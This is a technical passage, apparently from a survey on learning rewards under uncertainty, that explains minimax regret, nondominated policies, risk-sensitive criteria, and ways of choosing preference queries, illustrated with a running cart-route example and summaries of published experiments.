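Here V and Q are the rival's long-run values, and α·V averages V over the starting states. M is large enough that the third line has no effect unless I(s, a) = 1, in which case V(s) can't exceed the value of the action the rival takes. This is a mixed-integer programme with one yes-or-no variable I(s, a) for each state and action, so the server problem with 90 states and 10 actions would need 900 of them. Computing time rises faster than the number of states, which limits the exact method to small problems.

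A faster version lets I(s, a) take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into a linear programme. The resulting V is too high because it includes part of M. Regan and Boutilier therefore keep only the reward r, which is still in the feasible set, and solve the ordinary MDP for r to find how much f loses under it. This loss may not be the largest possible, so the method can understate max regret but never overstate it, and a user can't treat the reported figure as a guarantee. On random problems, the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average, and the error in max regret didn't grow with the number of states.

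### Why planning one step at a time fails

Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, works backwards one step at a time. Applied to regret, it would let the adversary choose a new reward function at every step, even though the user has only one.

Suppose the cart makes two trips, with the same x and y on both, and learns nothing in between. Route A has the lowest max regret for a single trip, so dynamic programming would choose A twice, with a max regret of 8. But taking A once and C once has a max regret of 7. If x = 10, the regret is 0 on A and 7 on C. If x = 2 and y = 6, it is 4 on A and 3 on C. Calculating this plan's max regret one trip at a time would give 4 + 7 = 11, because it would use x = 2 for the trip on A and x = 10 for the trip on C.

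*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) shows that dynamic programming does minimise max regret exactly in a class of goal-reaching problems where the uncertainties are independent. The two trips aren't in this class, because the same unknown x affects both.

### Policies that could still be best

The adversary's rival policy is always the best one for some reward in the feasible set. Such policies are called nondominated. All three routes are nondominated at first, but if the user answers no to "is y ≥ 2?", C is better than B for every remaining reward, and the system can stop considering B.

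*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) replaces the mixed-integer subproblem with a search over the nondominated policies. Given a list of these policies, the system takes each in turn as the rival g. With g fixed, r·g − r·f is linear in r, so a small linear programme finds the worst reward. The largest resulting value of r·g − r·f across the list is the max regret. On random problems with five actions and up to seven states, this took roughly a tenth of the time of the mixed-integer method.

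To build the list, they start with the best policy for an arbitrary reward. For each policy on the list, they try changing its action in a single state, and use a linear programme to look for a reward under which the altered policy beats everything on the list. If one exists, they solve the MDP for that reward and add the optimal policy. They prove that the list is complete when no single change produces a policy that beats the list under any feasible reward.

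The length of the list depends mainly on the number of unknown rewards. With a two-dimensional reward, raising the number of states from 4 to 64 increased the average number of nondominated policies only from 3.5 to 11. With 64 states and more unknowns, the growth was much steeper:

| Dimensions of the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
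| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Regan and Boutilier cite a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that computing minimax regret with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every problem would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems that have no known fast method. In practice, the system can work with just part of the list. Let ε be the most value, under any feasible reward, that the system would lose by choosing from the partial list instead of the full one. The minimax regret it computes is then too low by at most ε, and the max regret of its chosen policy is within 2ε of the minimum. In tests with 256 states and a six-dimensional reward, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding those policies took under two hours, but each later calculation took less than half a second.

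A system can compute the list of nondominated vector-valued functions, which is the slow step, before it interacts with the user. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy point out in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* that the system can also reuse the list for many users, because the list doesn't depend on any one user's preferences.

The 2010 method could not calculate ε while it ran. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) introduced a way to do this. Each policy on a partial list is the best of those listed over some region of the feasible set. Within that region the error is a convex function of the reward, so the largest error overall must be at a corner of some region. The algorithm checks the corners, adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest error, and stops when that error is small enough.

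They also update the list between questions. Each answer shrinks the feasible set, so the method can replace policies that can no longer be best. They tested this on a version of Coach, the system that prompts a person with dementia, with a list of fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. With a fixed list, the guaranteed limit on regret never fell below about 18% of its starting value. When the method updated the list during the ten seconds allowed for each answer, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions.

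### Other rules for deciding

Minimax regret uses only the limits of the feasible set. If the system also has a probability distribution over rewards, it can use other rules. The table shows which route the system would pick under each rule, assuming a uniform prior over the cart's rectangle.

| Route | Lowest value | Average value | Value reached 95% of the time | Max regret | Regret exceeded 5% of the time |
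|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 2.4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 7.8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Choice | C | A | C | A | A |

Maximin makes most sense when falling below some floor would be a disaster and anything above it is a bonus. If the user goes out of business whenever a trip is worth less than 3, the cart should take C. Maximin also takes less computation, since each step requires solving only two linear programmes. But it doesn't account for what the user gives up, so C would remain the maximin choice even if x could be as high as 1,000.

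Maximising expected value earns the most on average if the probabilities are right. It is also simple once the system has a distribution over rewards. Because value is linear in the reward, the policy that is best for the average reward is also best on average, so the system only has to solve one ordinary MDP. Under the uniform prior, A loses 0.25 on average against the best route, so its worst case of 4 seems unlikely. But the choice depends on the prior being accurate, and a policy with a positive expected value can still carry a serious risk, such as a 1% chance of losing 90 alongside a 99% chance of gaining 1.

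Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007) presents a percentile criterion as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism. The system chooses the policy with the highest value that it can guarantee with a chosen probability. A is worth at least 3 with probability 7/8, so a cart that requires 95% confidence takes C, and one that requires 80% takes A. Regan and Boutilier object that the approach gives no bound on performance and isn't fully Bayesian. Someone also has to choose the percentile, and the cart's decision can depend on that choice.

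*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) applies the percentile to regret instead of value. The method draws many reward functions from the posterior after a demonstration and calculates a policy's regret under each one. It then sorts the results and takes, for example, the 95th percentile, moving slightly further up the list to allow for sampling error. For the cart, using regret instead of value changes the choice at the 95% level from C to A.

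They tested the method in a driving simulator, with a single demonstration of 100 steps in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit another car. They then rated three policies, where a lower figure should mean a safer choice:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
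| Stays on the road, aims for cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Under the worst-case bound, the only safe policy ranked last of the three. It used the lanes differently from the demonstrator, and the bound allowed for the possibility of rewards that depended only on lanes. The percentile method ranked the policies correctly because the demonstration had made such rewards improbable. This is good evidence against judging policies by rewards that conflict with the demonstration. It is weaker evidence against minimax regret, because the bound allowed any weights of a fixed total size, while a feasible set would exclude those under which the demonstrated driving was poor.

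The percentile is also only as reliable as the model of the user. Brown and Niekum tested a demonstrator who chose a fifth of its actions at random. When they set β to 50, which treats the user as almost perfect, their method often underestimated the policy's regret. Values of β between 1 and 10 gave accurate bounds.

A percentile also doesn't measure how bad the remaining cases are. Conditional value at risk averages over them. For route A, the average regret in the worst 5% of cases is 2.5. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) combine this kind of tail average with expected return, weighting the two by the user's aversion to risk. They report better overall performance than either a maximin method or one that ignored risk. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach, which still needs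 a distribution over rewards, to distributions learned from preferences between demonstrated trajectories, and reports large improvements over other imitation methods when demonstrations are few.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that isn't chosen can change the choice among the others. Suppose a fourth route, D, is worth 12 − x, perhaps because it suits users with the opposite tastes. If x is 2, D is worth 10, so A's max regret rises from 4 to 8. D's max regret is also 8, B's is still 10 and C's is still 7. The cart now takes C instead of A, though the user has said nothing new about either. Maximin and expected value don't have this problem, because they score each route on its own.

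When a user has given only bounds, minimax regret still seems the best default of these rules. It needs no prior, and it accounts for how much better another policy might have been for the user. If the designer trusts a prior, expected value or a tail average makes better use of the information.

### Any evidence, any purpose

Regan and Boutilier designed their method for choosing policies and tested it with bound queries. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) generalises both the goal and the evidence. It treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward, whether the feedback is a demonstration, a comparison or a statement such as "this action is worth 80% of that whole trip".

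The purpose enters through a loss L(r, z), the cost of choosing z if r is the true reward. The system then chooses the z that minimises

max over r in ℛ of L(r, z)

When the purpose is planning, z is a policy and the loss is its regret, so the worst-case loss is max regret. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that purpose. Skalse and colleagues had asked only whether all the remaining rewards lead to the same decision. Measuring the loss is more useful than this yes-or-no test, because a system can often tolerate a small loss.

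The same feedback can be enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. After a perfect user takes route A once, the worst-case loss from choosing a route is 0. If A then closes, the worst-case loss rises to 3. The user's choice also shows little about how much better A is than B. The difference could be anything from 0 to 10, so the best estimate is 5, which may be wrong by as much as 5.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves only problems of this last kind. It estimates the difference in value between two given policies and doesn't search for a good one. It finds the largest difference, U, and the smallest, L, over all rewards in the feasible set. Finding each is a convex problem, which is much easier to solve than minimax regret. The algorithm returns the midpoint, (U + L)/2, as its estimate, along with the largest possible error, (U − L)/2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that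 this works with estimated policies and transition probabilities, and that the data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Their one experiment simulates a user, Alice, with unknown values for three objects on a road. After six pieces of feedback, the difference in value between the two policies could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm estimated it as 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, as many methods do, could have led to an error as large as 1.64. Because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

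### Preparing more than one policy

So far the system has had to commit to one policy before learning the true reward. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider cases where the uncertainty disappears just before the work starts, too late to prepare a new policy. For example, a rescue team can train for only a few plans and may not learn which roads are blocked until it arrives. The system therefore prepares k policies and uses the best one once it knows the true model.

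For the cart, preparing only A leaves a maximum regret of 4. Preparing A and B reduces it to 1, because there is regret only if both are worth less than C, and A is worth at least 2. Preparing all three routes reduces it to 0.

Lutz and colleagues work with a finite list of possible MDPs, which may differ in rewards, transition probabilities or both, and they allow only deterministic policies. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even when k = 1. Their algorithm, KAPS, divides the possible MDPs into k groups and looks for the policy with the lowest max regret in each group. It abandons a division or a partly built policy as soon as a lower bound shows that it can't beat the best solution so far.

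With k = 1 and a limit of five minutes, KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of 13 test problems and came within 0.01 on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine, compared with three for an earlier exact method. Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most on every type of problem, and eliminated it on two types. These problems had between five and 20 possible MDPs, far fewer than the rewards in a typical feasible set, so the results may not carry over to a user the system knows very little about.

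The method also assumes that someone reveals the true model, but a user's reward function is never revealed. The nearest equivalent is to show the user the k policies and let them choose. The same guarantee holds if they choose correctly. A user who can't put a number on x or y may still know whether they prefer A or B.

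## Choosing questions that lower the worst-case loss

If the cart takes route A now, it may lose up to 4 compared with the best route. A user who accepts that possible loss needn't answer any questions. If 4 is too much, the system can keep asking, because each answer shrinks the feasible reward set, which can lower minimax regret but never raise it. Braziunas and Boutilier let the system stop once minimax regret reaches an acceptable level, or earlier if the questions become too burdensome. When minimax regret is zero, no other policy can do better under any remaining reward, so the chosen policy is provably optimal.

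The harder problem is finding questions that lower the worst-case loss quickly. Regan and Boutilier give two rules for choosing bound queries. Both set the threshold at the midpoint of the reward's range, so either answer halves the range. The rules differ in which reward the query is about.

### Which reward to ask about

One rule, "halve the largest gap", asks about the reward with the widest range. The gap for action a in state s is

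Δ(s, a) = highest r(s, a) in ℛ − lowest r(s, a) in ℛ

and the system picks the state-action pair with the largest gap.

The current-solution rule also takes account of how much each reward matters. The system computes the minimax-regret policy f and the rival policy g that causes f's worst loss. It then picks the pair with the highest value of

max{ f(s, a) Δ(s, a), g(s, a) Δ(s, a) }

A policy's value is r·f, so f(s, a) Δ(s, a) is how much f's value changes as r(s, a) moves from one end of its range to the other. A reward with a gap of 2 that the policy collects ten times scores 20, while a reward with a gap of 8 that it collects once scores 8. A reward that neither policy collects scores 0, because learning it couldn't change how f compares with g.

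For the cart, f is route A and g is route B. Route A scores 1 × 8 = 8, route B scores 1 × 6 = 6 and route C scores 0. The system therefore asks "is x ≥ 6?", where 6 is the midpoint of x's range.

| Answer | Max regret of A | Max regret of B | Max regret of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| No | 4 | 6 | 3 | C |

If the user answers yes, the cart can take A and the system can stop asking questions, even though it has never asked about y. If the user answers no, the cart switches to C and could still lose 3 if either x or y turns out to be 6.

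If a minimax regret of 3 is still too high, the system might ask "is y ≥ 3?" next. A no would send the cart back to A with a max regret of 1, but a yes would leave the minimax regret at 3. Asking "is x ≥ 4?" after that yes would lower it to 2 or 1, depending on the answer. So a question can fail to lower the regret by itself and still help the next one do so. Neither rule involves planning ahead like this, or even calculating how each answer would change the regret.

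The gap rule would also begin with "is x ≥ 6?", because x has the widest range. But if the cart had a fourth route, D, worth between −20 and 2, the gap rule would select its first two questions about D, even though D can never beat C. The current-solution rule would not select any questions about D.

The midpoint isn't always a good threshold. It works well for the cart because B can't be worth more than 6, so a yes settles which option is better. If x could be as high as 14, both rules would ask "is x ≥ 8?", and a no would leave the minimax regret at 4. Asking "is x ≥ 6?" instead would lower it to at most 3.

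Regan and Boutilier also let the user answer "I'm not sure", which they take to mean that the reward is close to the threshold. This narrows the range more than a yes or a no would. The interpretation is reasonable if the user finds the two options about equally good, but bad if the user has no idea.

### How many questions the rules needed

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A program answered the questions by checking a true reward function that was hidden from the system. For each rule, they tried choosing the policy by minimax regret and by maximin.

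The current-solution rule with minimax regret did best. It took fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, but the system needed the remaining questions to prove it. A user who trusts the system may prefer to stop earlier and give up the guarantee.

Under the current-solution rule, the ranges of the rewards still added up to 67.8% of their original length by the end. Under the gap rule they had shrunk to 15.6%, yet regret fell more slowly. The answers to the gap rule's questions gave much more information about the user's rewards, but they were less useful for deciding what to do. The current-solution rule selected no questions about most of the rewards and as many as eight about a few, enough to halve a range eight times, to 1/256 of its original length.

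The remaining uncertainty is harmless only while the environment stays the same. If roadworks close route A, a yes to "is x ≥ 6?" doesn't help the system choose between B and C. A system that expects such changes has a reason to ask about rewards that don't affect its current decision.

Maximin was a poor guide to choosing questions. After the first few questions, the current-solution rule with minimax regret produced policies with higher worst-case values than maximin did, though worst-case value is what maximin tries to raise. The cart example suggests why. Maximin chooses C, which has no gap, and the maximin version of the rule weights gaps only by how often the chosen policy collects each reward. Every reward therefore scores 0, and the rule gives no reason to ask about x or y.

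Regan and Boutilier also tried the rules on the problem of sharing resources between two servers, which has 900 state-action pairs. Under the current-solution rule, the minimax regret and the true loss fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Those questions covered about 106 different pairs, or 12% of the total, compared with about 68% for the maximin version. The faster method they used can understate max regret, so the minimax regret figure isn't a strict guarantee. The true loss is better evidence that the policies were good, but a system can measure it only in a simulation.

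The number 900 also makes the result look more impressive than it is, because as few as 26 numbers can determine the whole reward function. Halving the range of each number seven times would take 182 questions and leave each range at less than 1% of its original size.

In this application, the "user" is a server, which has to run lengthy simulations to find out what a given share of the resources is worth. Asking a server two hundred questions may be practical, but a person would probably give up long before answering that many standard gambles.

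### Guaranteed loss and actual loss

Lowering max regret doesn't always lower the user's actual loss. Suppose the true rewards are x = 5 and y = 1. Before asking anything, the cart chooses A, the best route. It then asks "is x ≥ 6?", the user correctly says no, and the cart switches to C. Max regret falls from 4 to 3, but the actual loss rises from 0 to 2.

Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, measured both kinds of loss. They compared bound queries with advice, in which the user names the best action in a particular state. Advice amounts to a one-step demonstration. If the user recommends action a in state s, the system keeps only the rewards for which

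Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every other action b

and it can add these conditions to its search for the worst reward. The two rules for choosing questions can also choose the state that the advice is about.

Benavent and Zanuttini also tested a richer form of advice that includes the user's reason. They give the example of a driver who prefers one of two roads because it overlooks a canyon. A navigation system that hears only "take that road" may switch to the shorter road at the next junction. If the driver also mentions the canyon, the system can stay on the scenic road until the canyon and switch afterwards. Formally, the user names the outcome t with the highest value of

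P(t | s, a) V(t) + (1 − P(t | s, a)) V_min

where V is the long-run value under the user's own reward and V_min is the value of the worst state. Take a lottery with a 1/4 chance of 100, a 1/2 chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. The user would name the 100, which contributes 25 to the average, against 5 for the 10. If the top prize were only 15, it would contribute 3.75, and the user would name the 10.

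The first tests used random problems with 20 to 50 states, where the system didn't know the rewards of two-thirds of the states. Over ten rounds, averaged across 50 simulations, bound queries lowered the guaranteed loss most, while advice lowered the actual loss most. Adding the hoped-for outcome made little difference when the user gave one piece of advice per round.

The results differ because the two kinds of evidence rule out different rewards. A bound query removes the extreme values that the adversary uses to create a large regret. Advice moves the system's policy closer to the user's, but it doesn't show how much better the recommended action is, and it may leave extreme rewards possible in other states. Benavent and Zanuttini add that the two measures can differ greatly when the true reward is far from the middle of the feasible set.

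Puzzlingly, advice left the system with a higher max regret than no advice did. This can't happen if the system calculates minimax regret exactly and measures it the same way throughout. The finding that bound queries give better guarantees is plausible, but the measurement method may account for part of the gap.

The comparison of actual losses also favours advice in two ways. First, ten rounds is a short test for bound queries, since Regan and Boutilier needed nearly 50 to get close to the best policy in a problem with 50 unknown rewards. Second, the simulated adviser always knew the best action. In a long task, a user would need to have solved much of the problem already to know this, whereas answering a bound query only requires judging an immediate reward.

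Benavent and Zanuttini then let the adviser look at the system's policy once and recommend all the actions together, 17 on average. Giving fewer than ten pieces of advice one at a time worked better, probably because the adviser could respond to each new policy. Giving advice in rounds also worked better in small grid worlds.

Choosing advice round by round failed in a family of diamond-shaped problems, where the states spread out from a starting point to a wide middle row and then narrow to a goal. Every shortest path crosses one state in the middle row, and the system doesn't know the rewards there. Both selection rules had trouble finding useful advice away from the path the system already planned to take, so ten rounds achieved little. Giving all the advice at once worked very well in these problems if it included the hoped-for outcomes, because they showed which way the user was trying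 to go.

### Using regret to choose comparisons

A bound query moves only one limit, so its effect is fairly easy to predict. The effect of a comparison on minimax regret is harder to estimate, as Braziunas and Boutilier note, because the answer links several unknown values, but a well-chosen comparison can be worth the extra effort of estimating it.

If the cart's user compares A with B and prefers A, only C can still be better than A, and since x is at least 2, taking A can't lose more than 1. If the user prefers B, then y is at least x, and so at least 2, and taking B can't lose more than 1 either. Either answer lowers the max regret from 4 to 1, whereas asking "is x ≥ 6?" may leave it at 3. A preference for A removes only 8 of the 48 units of area, so the area an answer removes can be a poor measure of its usefulness.

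The cart could also have reached a max regret of 1 by preparing both A and B and letting the user choose. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) show in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that, in general, the best set of options to offer the user under minimax regret is also the best set to ask them to compare, if the system looks only one question ahead. A system can therefore make a recommendation and ask a useful question at the same time.

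In 2020, Wilde, Kulić and Smith, in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, applied max regret to comparisons between robot trajectories. They describe each path by a list of features φ, and its cost to the user is c(P, w) = w·φ(P), where w holds the user's hidden weights. Let P be the cheapest path under weights w_P and Q the cheapest under w_Q. The system shows the user the pair with the highest value of

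p(w_P) p(w_Q) [ c(P, w_Q)/c(Q, w_Q) + c(Q, w_P)/c(P, w_P) ]

where p is the probability of the weights given the answers so far. The first ratio compares what the user would pay for P with what they would pay for Q if w_Q were true, and the second covers the opposite mistake. The system is looking for two paths that are each plausibly the best, but would each be a costly mistake if the other were right.

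If we use differences in reward instead of ratios and ignore the probabilities, the cart's three possible comparisons score 14 for A against B (4 + 10), 8 for A against C (1 + 7), and 6 for B against C (3 + 3). The system would ask the user to compare A and B, the comparison that also lowers max regret the most.

Finding the highest-scoring pair exactly is difficult, so Wilde and colleagues sample possible weights, compute the best path for each and search for that pair among those paths. They compared this rule with one that chooses questions by information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward. Simulated users answered ten questions in each of three tasks. An error of 0.05 means that the learned path was about 5% worse than the user's best path.

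| Task | Regret rule | Information-gain rule |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, few features | Faster from the second to the eighth question | Slightly better at the end |
| Driving, more features | Average error close to 0 after eight questions | Median error about 0.05 after ten |
| Mobile robot, 19 weights | Nearly every run reached the best path after five questions | Median error 0 after eight, but average about 0.15 |

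The regret rule was no better at recovering the weights. In the simpler driving task it was worse, and in the mobile robot task both rules did badly. The regret rule still found good paths because many different weights lead to the same path. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) accordingly describe it in *APReL*, a software library of such rules, as a way to find the best behaviour rather than the reward function.

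The questions were also easier for the simulated user to answer. In the simpler driving task, the user had a 94% chance of picking the better path under the regret rule and an 84% chance under the information-gain rule. With more features, the chances were 96% and 92%, and for the mobile robot both were 99%. This is because errors in the noisy-choice model are rarer when the options differ more. Real people may not find the questions easier, since two very different paths may be hard to compare if each is better in its own way.

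Wilde and colleagues then checked how well performance in one situation predicted performance in others. In the simpler driving task, the error in the path predicted it well (a correlation of 0.92), but the error in the weights predicted it poorly (0.28). For the mobile robot, neither error was predictive. Its weights described particular areas the user wanted the robot to use or avoid, so a trip through one part of the building gave little information about the rest.

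### Tests with people

Regan and Boutilier, Benavent and Zanuttini, and Wilde, Kulić and Smith all tested their rules on simulated users, so their results show how quickly the rules work when the answers fit the assumed model. Later studies with people have tested related methods more often than these exact rules.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let users move a slider to show how strongly they preferred one path. In a driving simulation with 20 questions, the slider raised the reward collected under the regret rule from 97% to 100% of the maximum, and the information-gain rule improved by the same amount. They then ran two studies with 18 and 14 people, but used only information-gain and random questions, so they did not test the regret rule with people.

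A larger experiment tested maximin. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked online workers to compare policies for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. There were 25 policies, each with 16 features, such as the number of life-years saved and the chance of survival in each age group. The system chose the question that would allow the best recommendation after the least helpful answer:

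max over questions, min over answers, max over policies, min over utilities of u·x

Here x lists a policy's features and u lists the user's weights on them. The set of possible weights allowed for a limited total error in the answers, so one mistake didn't necessarily rule out the user's true weights.

Each worker answered ten maximin questions and ten random ones, in an order that varied between workers. The system made one recommendation from each set of answers, and the worker then chose between the two without knowing which was which. Among the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the one based on the maximin questions and 61 chose the other. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. It shows that choosing questions for their effect on the worst case can help real people, even when their answers are inconsistent. But random questions are a weak baseline, and the experiment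 didn't test minimax regret.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, but they chose comparisons to shrink the range of possible weights rather than to lower maximum regret.

The closest test of regret-based questions involved 40 people choosing among 100 apartments. According to Johnston and colleagues, the system used both comparisons and standard gambles, chosen to reduce the regret of its recommendation. The participants also went through all 100 apartments themselves, then compared their favourites with the ones the system rated highly. This check is demanding because it doesn't rely on the system's model of the user. But renting an apartment is a single decision, whereas in an MDP a person would have to answer similar questions about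 individual states and actions, whose importance depends on how often a policy reaches them.

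## Choosing questions that carry the most information

A system can choose questions to minimise regret, the loss that could remain after the answer. If it has a probability distribution over rewards, it can instead choose the question whose answer is expected to provide the most information. For the cart, the two methods lead to different first questions.

### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to learn how people want a car to drive. Their system generated pairs of trajectories that the car could physically follow, rather than picking from a fixed list, and looked for the pair whose answer would remove the most "volume" from the set of possible rewards.

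Volume here means total probability before rescaling. When the user gives answer q to question Q, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each reward function r by P(q | Q, r), the chance that a user with that reward would give that answer. The total then falls below 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If P(q) is the average of P(q | Q, r) over the current distribution, the expected volume removed is

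Σ P(q) (1 − P(q))

where the sum runs over the possible answers. For a user who never makes mistakes and a uniform prior, this is the share of the cart's rectangle that the system expects to rule out. "Is x ≥ 6?" scores 0.5. "A or B?" removes 8 units of area with probability 5/6 and 40 units with probability 1/6, which averages 13.3 of the 48 units and scores 0.28.

The system picks the best next question without planning any further. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out that volume removal is submodular, meaning that a question never removes more volume by being asked later. This limits how far the one-step approach can fall behind the best sequence of questions. In driving simulations, Sadigh and colleagues' method learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate their own trajectories.

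### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a serious flaw in volume removal. Suppose the system asks the user to choose between route A and itself. Under the noisy-choice model, each answer has probability 0.5 whatever the rewards are. Either answer therefore halves the probability of every reward function, which gives the question a score of 0.5, the highest possible with two options. But rescaling restores the original distribution, so the system learns nothing. "A or B?" scores 0.32 at β = 1, so a system using volume removal would ask the useless question instead.

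Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always achieves the maximum volume removal score. They suggest that the method works in practice only because optimisation software tends to stop at more informative questions before it finds the true maximum.

Questions with nearly identical options have the same problem, because they also split the answers almost evenly. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning the user's preferred speed, which could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the robot might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but hardly anyone could tell the two movements apart.

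Their alternative is to maximise information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward. It equals

H(q | Q) − average over r of H(q | Q, r)

where H is entropy. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p of yes, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unsure the system is about what the user will say. The second measures how unsure the user would be, averaged over the possible rewards. A good question is therefore one where the system can't predict the answer but the user would find it obvious.

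Comparing A with itself scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For a user who never makes mistakes, "is x ≥ 6?" scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. At β = 1, the same question scores 0.45 bits, because the user is often unsure when x is close to 6.

Choosing questions by information gain takes about as much computation as choosing them by volume removal. It also has a similar guarantee, if we ignore sampling errors and assume a finite list of questions. The one-step approach gets at least 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions. Guaranteeing 95% takes about three times as many.

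Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. Each question has a cost in bits, and the system stops when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. If every question costs 0.5 bits, "is x ≥ 6?" is worth asking a perfect user but not a user with β = 1. Lower costs can also favour pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. However, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. A limit on acceptable regret is easier to set, because regret has the same units as the reward.

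They tested the two rules on 15 people in simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks, and on 12 people with a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart when answering these questions, and they preferred the behaviour learned from them.

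This is good evidence against volume removal, and it comes from people's own judgements instead of a model of them. It is weaker evidence that information gain makes questions easy in general. Simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to random questions.

Letting users answer "about equal" helps volume removal, because comparing an option with itself no longer gets the top score. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested volume removal and information gain with this answer allowed and found that learning was still faster with information gain.

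### The value of the best option after the answer

Neither volume removal nor information gain considers whether an answer will change what the system does. APRIL, the method that learns to score a robot's trajectories from an expert's rankings, does. Akrour and colleagues have the robot show the expert a new trajectory u and ask whether it is better than u*, the best one so far. They choose the u with the highest expected utility of selection:

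average over w of max(w·u, w·u*)

Here w ranges over the weights that fit the expert's answers so far. The formula gives the average value of whichever trajectory the expert picks, so a candidate scores well if it has a real chance of being much better than u*.

For the cart with a uniform prior, route A is the best option so far, with an average value of 6. Routes B and C both have an average value of 3, but B is more worth comparing with A. The better of A and B is worth 6.22 on average, while the better of A and C is worth only 6.06, because B could be worth as much as 6 and C is always worth 3.

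Averaging over every possible w is too slow when there are many weights. Akrour and colleagues therefore divide the possible values of w into those that favour u and those that favour u*, use one central point to represent each group, and estimate how probable each group is. They tested this shortcut by choosing among 1,000 candidates with 10 to 100 weights. It performed about as well as averaging over 10,000 sampled values of w, though it became less accurate as the number of weights grew. The shortcut loses the exact formula's guarantee of near-optimal questions.

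### When information and regret disagree

The table compares four possible first questions for the cart, assuming a uniform prior and a user who never makes mistakes. Before any question, route A has the highest average value, 6, and the minimax regret is 4.

| Question | Average area removed | Information | Average value of the best route after the answer | Max regret after the least helpful answer |
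|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is x ≥ 6? | 24 | 1 bit | 6 | 3 |
| B or C? | 24 | 1 bit | 6 | 4 |
| A or B? | 13.3 | 0.65 bits | 6.22 | 1 |
| A or C? | 10.5 | 0.54 bits | 6.06 | 3 |

The first two questions each give a full bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide, but neither raises the average value of the cart's choice. Even if the user says x is below 6, x averages 4, so A remains the best route. Even if the user prefers B to C, y averages 4.5, which is less than A's average of 6.

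The question "A or B?" gives only 0.65 bits of information, because the user will probably say A. But asking it raises the average value to 6.22, close to the 6.25 that a system would average if it knew x and y exactly. It also gives the best guarantee on maximum regret of the four questions.

Information gain counts all reductions in uncertainty about the rewards equally. Learning whether x is closer to 7 or 9 counts as much as learning something that would change the route, even if the value of x would not. The current-solution rule partly avoids this problem.

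The extra information can still help if the environment changes. If roadworks close A, "B or C?" becomes the most useful of the four questions, raising the average value from 3 to 3.75.

### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

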